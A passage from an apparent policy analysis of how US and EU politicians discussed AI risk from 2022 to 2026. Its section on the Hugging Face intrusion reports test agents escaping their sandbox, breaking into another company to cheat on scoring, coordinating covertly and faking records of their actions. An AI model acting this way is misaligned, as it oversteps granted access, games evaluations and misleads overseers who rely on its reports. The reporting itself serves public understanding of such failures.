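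The Parliament adopted the committee's conclusions in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. In them, it asked for a debate focused on AI's enormous potential, warned of risks to fundamental rights, especially privacy, and complained that the EU had fallen behind in the technology race (IEU Monitoring, 2022), a concern its members have often raised since.

### Spring 2026

By September 2025 two prominent MEPs, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, had signed an international call for global standards on AI. The signatories cited fears of engineered pandemics, disinformation, human rights abuses and loss of human control, according to Euronews (2025). Two years earlier Benifei had dismissed "apocalyptic scenarios".

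In late February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI, which wants to pause the development of superintelligence, met MEPs in Brussels together with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook. Russell told them that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence. That range is higher than the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier would suggest, since half of them gave 5 per cent or more, but the survey question did not assume that superintelligence would arrive.

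In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the members who spoke were receptive. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, said that "something terrible might happen" unless the pace of development is regulated. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, saw growing momentum towards a moratorium. Benifei called loss of control a real threat and also raised job losses. This is a campaign group's account of its own event, and it quotes four of the Parliament's 720 members, all of whom had chosen to come.

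In Washington, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on 16 April called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected customers. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a discussion that ranged widely:

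- Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".
- Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set guardrails and that in ten years "the house is on fire".
- Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if people felt the effects of AI before Congress had prepared for them.
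- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots.
- William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about AI-made pornographic images of real people.
- Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, and the technology's energy use and effect on the climate.
- Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared a panellist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

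One witness, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Apart from Crane's question, much of the agenda covered privacy, fake images, jobs and energy, which are commonly seen as European concerns.

Three weeks later, on 6 May, the Parliament's internal market committee debated the risks of Mythos, and MEPs talked mainly about security, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic had declined to attend. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, warned of large-scale cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, asked whether Europe could defend itself. Leila Chaibi of The Left expected freely available models with similar abilities within six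 to twelve months, including from China. Gheorghe Piperea, a Romanian in the ECR group, came closest to describing an AI that goes wrong without an attacker when he said that a model like Mythos might invent conflicts that did not exist.

When the full Parliament debated the subject on 19 May, the main worry was dependence on the US. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, Benifei wanted "equivalent firepower", and Lagodinsky called for a European AI defence shield. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted Europe to obtain access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Beata Szydło, the former Polish prime minister, regretted that the EU was losing the race. None of the members quoted from either debate mentioned extinction. Their worries were much like those of members of Congress about China, except that their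 rival, the US, was ahead of them.

The same priorities appear in a June letter in which 45 MEPs asked for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Five of the Parliament's vice-presidents signed *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, along with members of the centre-right, socialist, liberal and Left groups. The letter is mostly about competitiveness, jobs, health care and autonomous weapons. It mentions superintelligence once, as something the US and China are racing to build. It also lists bias, misinformation and system failures among the concerns about AI, and warns that errors in military systems could cause unintended escalation. It does not mention loss of control, though some signatories may have had it in mind.

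### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Nobody had told the agent to attack anyone. It escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it and reached the internet to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

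On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, published the findings of three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring system worked. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of what an agent had done, although METR described the faking as small-scale. These details come from MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

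This was a temporary loss of control in which software pursued a goal its developers did not intend, coordinated against them and hid some of the evidence. But the goal was a high score, and the agents did not need to harm people to get it. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report is referring to a lasting, large-scale loss of control, so its finding can be true even though this incident occurred.

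The first members of Congress to respond to the incident made practical requests. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited it when they introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used it to argue for more money for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After Anthropic reported that three of its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and pressed for hearings and her own oversight bill.

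### Congress after the Anthropic warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. The Indian Express reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance of that happening within the next ten years above 10 per cent. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years.

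*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress responded that week, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* and Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) include further responses.

| Member | Party and role | Response | Reported by |
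|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican, Florida | Asked for a special session of Congress on AI | Solender |
| Ted Cruz | Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee | Called the warnings "scary stuff" on television | Hindustan Times |
| Josh Hawley | Republican senator, Missouri | Opened an investigation into OpenAI | Business Standard |
| Nathaniel Moran | Republican, Texas | Wanted AI "to flourish", with prudent policy on its risks | Solender |
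| Mike Johnson | Republican, Speaker of the House | Scheduled a bill on data centres but nothing broader on AI | Solender |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent senator, Vermont | Announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Business Standard |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat, California | Proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft | Hindustan Times |
| Mark Kelly | Democratic senator, Arizona | Said Washington "needs to wake up" | The Indian Express |
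| Chris Van Hollen | Democratic senator, Maryland | Urged talks with China on safety guardrails | Hindustan Times |
| Hakeem Jeffries | Democrat, House minority leader | Had not decided whether to back a select committee on AI | Solender |
| Unnamed senior committee member | Democrat | Said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" | Solender |

The division was sharper between leaders and ordinary members than between the parties. Johnson gave no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. Several Democrats spoke of taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and blamed Republicans for the delay. The unnamed Democrat added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually lose credibility, which supports campaigners' decision to leave such predictions out of their briefings.

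Cruz's behaviour shows how hard it is to infer a legislator's beliefs from a single remark. In the same period, he and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, both shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes and warn about AI destroying civilisation. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz may have been frightened by the warning and suspicious of the person giving it, or he may have found each attitude useful with a different audience.

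None of the members quoted in these reports said in their own words that AI could end humanity. They called the situation urgent, frightening or dangerous, and left the claim about extinction to the researchers. In his letter to OpenAI, Hawley likewise cited researchers on existential threats, then asked about the immediate danger of agents entering computer systems without permission. He also accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue after it knew agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment had not established when OpenAI found out, but Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limits and asked for more information.

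### Brussels in the same months

MEPs mostly responded calmly to the same warnings. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who co-chairs the Parliament's group monitoring AI, replied that the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario in the AI Act. Benifei, the other co-chair, said Europe now had to enforce the act in full. Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, adds that some officials saw an opportunity, since they could now say Brussels had understood the risks early. The Parliament scheduled a debate on the extinction warnings for 30 September.

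Both chairmen had reason to defend the AI Act, which Benifei had helped write. Their calm also doesn't show whether they thought extinction was plausible. McNamara's answer makes sense if he considered the danger real and covered by law, or if he thought it remote and wanted to change the subject.

By October the tone had become more urgent. The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that, in a plenary debate on 22 October, several members compared AI's potential dangers to those of nuclear weapons. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and mandatory tests before AI systems reach the market. Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the US and China, and cited the agents that had escaped their test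 environments.

MEPs disagreed over how to regulate AI within the EU. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, accused Greens and socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fell behind. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six months to a year. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Members also criticised the Commission for withdrawing a proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

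### Different beliefs or different triggers?

What legislators say about AI changes with the occasion, which suggests that American and European members don't hold firmly different beliefs about the danger. Benifei spoke about loss of control when Russell was in the room, about firepower when the subject was Mythos, and about enforcement when journalists asked about Coxon. At a 2021 hearing that Chiappetta studied, Lagodinsky worried that private AI systems might replace people in public functions. In May 2026 he wanted a defence shield, and in October a treaty. Some of these shifts may be real changes of mind, but their timing follows the agenda closely.

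Congress as a whole shows the same pattern. According to the press reports cited above, 16 members asked for some kind of action in the week of the Anthropic warnings. Only five of them (Lieu, Sanders, Moran, Hawley and Blumenthal) were among the 21 whom *What Washington Says About AGI* had earlier identified as taking AGI seriously. The event determined when the other 11 spoke. They may have believed for years that AI was dangerous and found in Coxon a respectable reason to say so, or they may have begun to worry that week.

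Legislators responded more to testimony than to evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face had been public for seven weeks, and METR's findings for almost two weeks, when Coxon's post set off the rush of responses. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. The August recess may explain some of the delay, and several of the September letters were about Hugging Face, so the effects of the testimony and the evidence can't be fully separated.

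The same warnings led to a rush of proposals in Washington and business as usual in Brussels, so triggers do not explain everything. The most plausible reason for the difference is that the EU could point to an existing law, the AI Act, and Congress could not. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave a similar answer about hacking in May, when she told MEPs that existing law already provided the tools. Many MEPs rejected that answer, so it is unlikely that MEPs were calm in September simply because they all trusted the AI Act.

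US and EU legislators still differ in vocabulary. Lieu has talked about AI destroying the world and Crane about engineering destruction, while Kolář went no further than "something terrible". Members may differ in how likely they think extinction is. The sources may also explain some of the gap, since American reporters follow individual members closely and much of what MEPs say never reaches the English-language press.

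Votes would be a better test of belief than speeches, but there have been few. Congress had not voted on a general AI safety law by September, and a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 proposal to spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and safeguards had led to little. In November 2026 MEPs voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The resolution also called for electoral law reform, a right to protection of one's own likeness and a preference for European AI tools, so a member could have voted for it because of any one of these provisions.

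## What presidents, commissioners and ministers have said

Presidents and ministers can turn their words into orders, budgets or draft laws, so what they say about AI usually matters more than what a legislator says. But their statements are weak evidence of what they privately believe, because staff draft many of them and foreign governments are listening. The table compares the main statements of the US and EU executives.

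| Date | European Commission president | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Quotes the extinction statement to Parliament | Biden orders companies to share safety tests; Harris says present harms can be existential too |
| February 2025 | Promises €200 billion for AI at the Paris summit | Vance tells the same summit he has come to discuss opportunity, not safety |
| May to July 2025 | Expects AI to approach human reasoning in 2026 | Tells officials to remove misinformation from federal guidance on AI risk |
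| September 2026 | Backs a slower pace for self-improving models | Trump calls fears of extinction a hoax, then agrees with Xi on a channel for AI incidents |

### 2023 and 2024

On 13 September 2023 von der Leyen read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament, attributing it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts. She did not say how likely she thought extinction was. She said the window for steering AI responsibly was closing and the world needed a new global framework, according to Digi.no's *EU vil ha global regulering av kunstig intelligens*. In the same speech she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

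The Biden administration took a similar position in its executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies training the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order defined such models as those that could help make weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also told agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers.

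Two days later, in a speech in London, Vice President Kamala Harris accepted that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence and said they demanded global action. But she then described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Harris made this argument, which is usually attributed to Europeans, in the same week that her government issued the strictest federal order on AI the US had seen.

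The US and the EU also joined the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries agreed to at Britain's AI Safety Summit that week. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned bias and privacy. So in 2023 the two executives had much the same worries, and the common account of them was already inaccurate.

Biden's and von der Leyen's emphasis diverged in 2024. In an October national security memorandum, Biden directed the AI Safety Institute to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons. In November he and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Von der Leyen gave more space to what AI could do for the European economy in the programme for her second term, published in July, and promised start-ups access to supercomputers within 100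 days.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next big summit and named it the AI *Action* Summit. There, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and called for simpler European rules. In November 2023 his government had joined Germany and Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of stricter rules for the models underlying products like ChatGPT. That December, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. In these statements he worried mainly that Europe would miss out on the technology, which differs from the fears that the common account attributes to Americans and Europeans.

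At the summit, von der Leyen promised that the EU would mobilise €200 billion for AI. In the same week, the Commission withdrew its proposed law on compensation for people harmed by AI, and MEPs were still criticising the withdrawal in October 2026.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned European governments against tightening their rules on American companies. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. The US and Britain then declined to sign the closing statement, which about 60 countries, including France and China, endorsed.

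Three months after his Paris speech, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which competition between the US and China leads to AI killing everyone. Asked whether the US could pause if AI began to escape control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The speech shows what he wanted European governments to hear, but the interview suggests that he had thought about the danger more than the speech implied.

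### The Action Plan and the scholars' letter

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In it, the White House instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The institute had issued the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance to help organisations identify what could go wrong with their AI systems. The White House presented the change as a way to protect free speech.

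The same plan still directed the government to test whether frontier models could help hackers and weapons makers, and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. This was the closest that official US policy came to the common account, since the White House kept addressing catastrophic risks but dropped disinformation, one of the main concrete harms. However, American security practitioners ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

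Von der Leyen was meanwhile making bolder claims about how fast AI was advancing. At a conference on the EU budget in May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that it now expected this in 2026. She was explaining why budgets need to be flexible and did not mention any danger. In September she told Parliament that "a European AI is crucial for our independence" (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, 2025).

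More than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to retract her claims about human-level AI. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, the computer scientists Shrishak and Birhane (2025) wrote that she had echoed the speculation of American chief executives, whose claims the letter called "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". They also objected to the spending that followed from such claims. The Commission had written in its AI Continent plan that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and it wanted to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

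Shrishak and Birhane made the same complaint about Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He had said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, and he cited Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a speech about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Like von der Leyen, he used a claim about superhuman machines to argue for building more AI.

The letter's criticism of her evidence was fair, since she offered none, but her forecast looks less wild a year later. By September 2026 the leading companies were using their most advanced models to help train new ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026).

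### Trump and the Pentagon in September 2026

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon posted about leaving Anthropic, reporters asked Trump about the warnings. He said he had no concerns ("No, I don't have any") but was worried about what would happen if the US didn't win in AI. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as an answer about human extinction, while the Los Angeles Times presents it as one about the pace of AI progress. Trump told another reporter that "we'll always have something to stop them" and described it as "a little gear".

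At his golf course in Ireland on 13 September, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). But in the same answer he said, "We could put guardrails." Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that by the next day he was calling the fears a hoax and saying that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the US itself.

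The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was just as dismissive. At a defence industry conference in Washington, he attributed the warnings to fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could keep the risks in check. Michael was not neutral about the source of the warnings, because his department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies.

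Not everyone around Trump agreed. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about an unchecked "intelligence explosion", although "most of the administration is accelerationist". This is thin evidence about Bessent's beliefs, since it comes from one anonymous source in an industry that was lobbying on the question. It does fit with Trump's order in June for a framework for government oversight of the public release of the most advanced models. The framework's details were still classified in September. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked the federal government" because of its cyberattack capabilities and what it meant for national security.

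### Von der Leyen in September 2026

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen, by contrast, supported slowing down. Her main argument was that models then in development would allow hacking on a level "we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also cited models that help build more capable versions of themselves, agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code, and the alarm among developers after the Hugging Face incident. She said the chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling the EU that it was time to slow down, and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

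She also made the economic argument that Europe could never unlock AI's opportunities without dealing with its risks, according to the German press agency report *Weniger Tempo bei KI* in Rhein-Zeitung.

Von der Leyen does not seem to have used the word "extinction" in her 2026 State of the Union address. Help Net Security, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) and the Reuters report in Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), all cover the passage on AI at length without quoting the word. The strongest general phrase in the coverage is "enormous risks", in HotNews.ro's *von der Leyen spune că poziția Europei față de AI este clară*. In 2023 she quoted a warning of extinction and proposed a framework. In 2026 she apparently left the word out, named particular dangers and asked for a slowdown, so she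 described the danger more cautiously but demanded more.

Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* also covered disinformation, but mostly outside the passage on frontier AI. In the opening, she listed it with drones and hybrid attacks among the threats to European democracies, and she later named deepfake videos as a method of foreign campaigns. She treated disinformation as something hostile governments do to Europe, and AI as one of their tools.

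Her commitments were modest. She said she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and that the EU would work with Canada, Britain and other partners on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. She also promised European start-ups more computing power and new ways of combining public and private money, without giving figures. She announced no obligations for companies and gave no date for the meeting. Reuters described her as backing a pause, but in the words it quoted she asked only for a slower pace on "self-recursive" models.

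Several people who follow EU policy thought this fell short. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute praised her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Some MEPs were sceptical because most of the leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

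By mid-September 2026, von der Leyen was taking AI risk more seriously than Trump, a reversal of the usual order between the EU and the US. The reversal is clearest on loss of control and the pace of AI development. It is less clear on extinction, because von der Leyen never said she expected it, and Trump was the one who spoke of humanity's destruction, though he did so to dismiss it.

The two sides were closer on what companies should do than their language suggests. On the day of von der Leyen's speech, Michael went on television to oppose rules made in advance, which he called the European approach. But he also suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some development while they worked to understand the risks, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Von der Leyen was offering to support similar voluntary efforts.

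### Since the speech

Trump's next move was hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". After his summit with Xi in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

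Trump wanted US government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that the two leaders agreed to use the term. In White House usage, a "super intelligence incident" could therefore be an ordinary cyberattack that uses AI, and the phrase does not mean that either government expects AI to surpass humans. The channel shows that Washington thinks AI incidents could become dangerous between two nuclear powers, which is a much weaker claim than that AI could end humanity.

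EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Before the meeting, von der Leyen said they would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023 statement, then gave them a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind*. Afterwards, von der Leyen said he had set out the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI". She was more interested in what to do about it, and compared new models to medicines, which companies must test before selling.

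Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, used stronger language. He said he had taken from Hinton the need to intervene when companies design AI, so that it works for the benefit of mankind and "not for the ruination of mankind". In the reports from Dublin, no serving EU head of government came much closer to speaking of an existential risk. Martin was summarising someone else's warning, much as von der Leyen had in 2023, and he stressed that Hinton was "a scientist, not a policy expert".

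The official preparation for the meeting fit the common account of Europe much more closely. The European Council's note for leaders covered disinformation and foreign interference in elections, privacy, discrimination and cyberattacks on essential services, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). It also dealt at length with Europe's reliance on foreign chips, cloud services and models. Leaders discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, and António Costa, the president of the European Council, argued that the AI Act put the EU in a position to help set global standards. Runaway AI was also on the agenda, largely because leaders had invited Hinton. They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

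On 30 November von der Leyen again called for speed. Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models", she told a news conference, "and we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Eleven weeks earlier she had told Parliament that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Her call for speed is compatible with wanting the leading developers to slow down, since a European model as good as last year's best would add little to the danger. But someone worried about dependence on American companies would be expected to take the same position, whether or not she also worried about runaway AI. In a video message on 3 December she said that the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt, rather than the technology, and that people must keep control, according to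 Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026).

The promised meeting with the frontier labs does not appear to have happened by early December. Since the speech, the main reported discussion between EU leaders and an AI company has been with Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, who came to Dublin to talk about competitiveness.

### Repeating what the companies say

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen's speech copied the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "almost wholesale". The speech did resemble Amodei's rhetoric, and von der Leyen acknowledged the influence by citing the chief executives. But Amodei was not the only person using the phrase. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to establish international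 safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. These employees want governments to restrain their employers, so borrowing their language is different from borrowing a chief executive's.

Critics suspect the companies of two motives. Shrishak and Birhane think executives exaggerate what AI can do to attract money. Michael, from the opposite political direction, thinks some people are spreading fear to win decisions that benefit established companies. Both criticisms could be true of some executives, because rules that slow everyone down protect the companies already ahead, and saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful.

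A politician can still have good reasons to defer to developers. They see models before anyone else does and can measure how well those models break into computers. They were also asking governments to restrain their own business, which companies don't usually do without a reason, even if a slowdown would hurt the leaders less than their rivals. Politicians also had more than the companies' word to go on. METR had published outside researchers' findings on the Hugging Face incident, and Coxon had given up a job to speak out. Europe has few frontier developers, and Nicole Lemke of the policy institute interface told Soares and Jahangir that the ability to evaluate AI systems grows with experience at the frontier. Until the Commission has more of that expertise, it will have to rely partly on what others tell it.

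This argument supports some of the companies' claims better than others. If a developer reports that a model can find flaws in banking software, outsiders can repeat the test. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is a judgement about something that has never happened, and access to the models only partly helps in making it. Von der Leyen deferred mainly on claims that can be tested. Her speech focused on hacking and escaped agents and left out the probabilities that had dominated the news that week.

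Her speech is therefore decent evidence that the Commission takes hacking and loss of control seriously, but poor evidence of what she thinks about extinction. Even her call for a slower pace is weaker evidence of conviction than a restriction on European firms would have been, because asking mostly US-based companies to slow down did her little political harm at home.

Trump's statements need the same caution. He had political reasons to reassure people, since he was asking them to accept rapid growth in AI and data centres and was preparing to meet Xi. Before he called the warnings a hoax, his administration had shown interest in negotiating AI guardrails with China during his visit to Beijing that spring. He may well think extinction is absurd, and his dismissal shows that he did not want fear of it to slow American companies down, but his government may not have thought the technology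 was safe.

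## Reasons found in law, industry and geopolitics

Four differences between Washington and Brussels could explain why their officials talk about AI in different terms: their legal traditions, where the leading companies are based, the rivalry with China, and the limits on what EU institutions may regulate. All four existed in 2023, when Biden and von der Leyen had much the same worries, and in September 2026, when Trump dismissed the danger and von der Leyen asked for a slower pace. So none of them can be the whole explanation, but each might account for part of it.

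### Product safety and fundamental rights

EU law has long required manufacturers to show that goods such as toys and machinery are safe before selling them. A separate legal tradition protects people's fundamental rights, including privacy and equal treatment. *The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) describes the act as a combination of the two, and warns that it could fail if it ignores the differences between them. An engineer can test whether a kettle overheats, but there is no similar test for whether a limit on someone's privacy is justified.

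The EU extended familiar tools from product safety, liability and cybersecurity law to cover "immaterial" harm, meaning harm to people's rights rather than their bodies or property, according to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023). Officials who write such rules ask who makes the product, who uses it and whom it could hurt. These questions suit biased hiring software, which has a developer, an employer who uses it and a rejected applicant whose rights were violated, but they suit extinction badly because it has no precedent and would leave nobody to claim compensation. Officials trained in this tradition would therefore probably notice discrimination sooner than runaway AI, though this is an inference, because the paper describes the law and not what officials fear.

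In the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, "safety" mostly meant people's health and safety, or the "safety components" of products, according to *AI Safety* (2024). The paper argues that enthusiasm for AI safety had changed the wording by December 2023, and cites a European Parliament press release promising AI that "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". The press release is weak evidence for this, since a press officer could have written the same phrase in 2021.

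The product-safety tradition may have made Brussels slower to notice the risk of losing control of AI, but it also gave officials a ready way to deal with that risk once they had noticed it. After Hinton warned EU leaders in Dublin about runaway AI, von der Leyen compared new models to medicines, which companies must test before selling. Kim van Sparrentak similarly compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Both politicians treated a danger from frontier AI as a product defect.

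The tradition also doesn't guarantee ever more rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that would loosen or remove some of the AI Act's requirements. A month later, many EU officials told a visiting group of American state lawmakers that they supported this simplification, according to *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, an account by the German Marshall Fund, which organised the trip. The two sides agreed most easily on children's safety, which involves concrete harm and is supposedly a European kind of concern.

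### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects even some deliberate lies, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation. If a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts apply "strict scrutiny". The state must then prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would serve it. American rules on disinformation are therefore likely to fail often in court, even where officials want them, and several already have.

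California passed a law in 2024 against "materially deceptive" AI-made election content that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), though he agreed that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state's examples of deepfakes included a robocall, allegedly in Biden's voice, that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote.

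The law failed because of how California wrote it. It punished fakes that could hurt a candidate and ignored flattering ones, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, including people it had not harmed. California also had not shown that gentler measures, such as fact-checking labels, would not work. Mendez suggested the state could limit the law to demonstrable falsehoods about matters such as when and where to vote.

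That same month, he struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block such content. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that he relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and gave no opinion on free speech.

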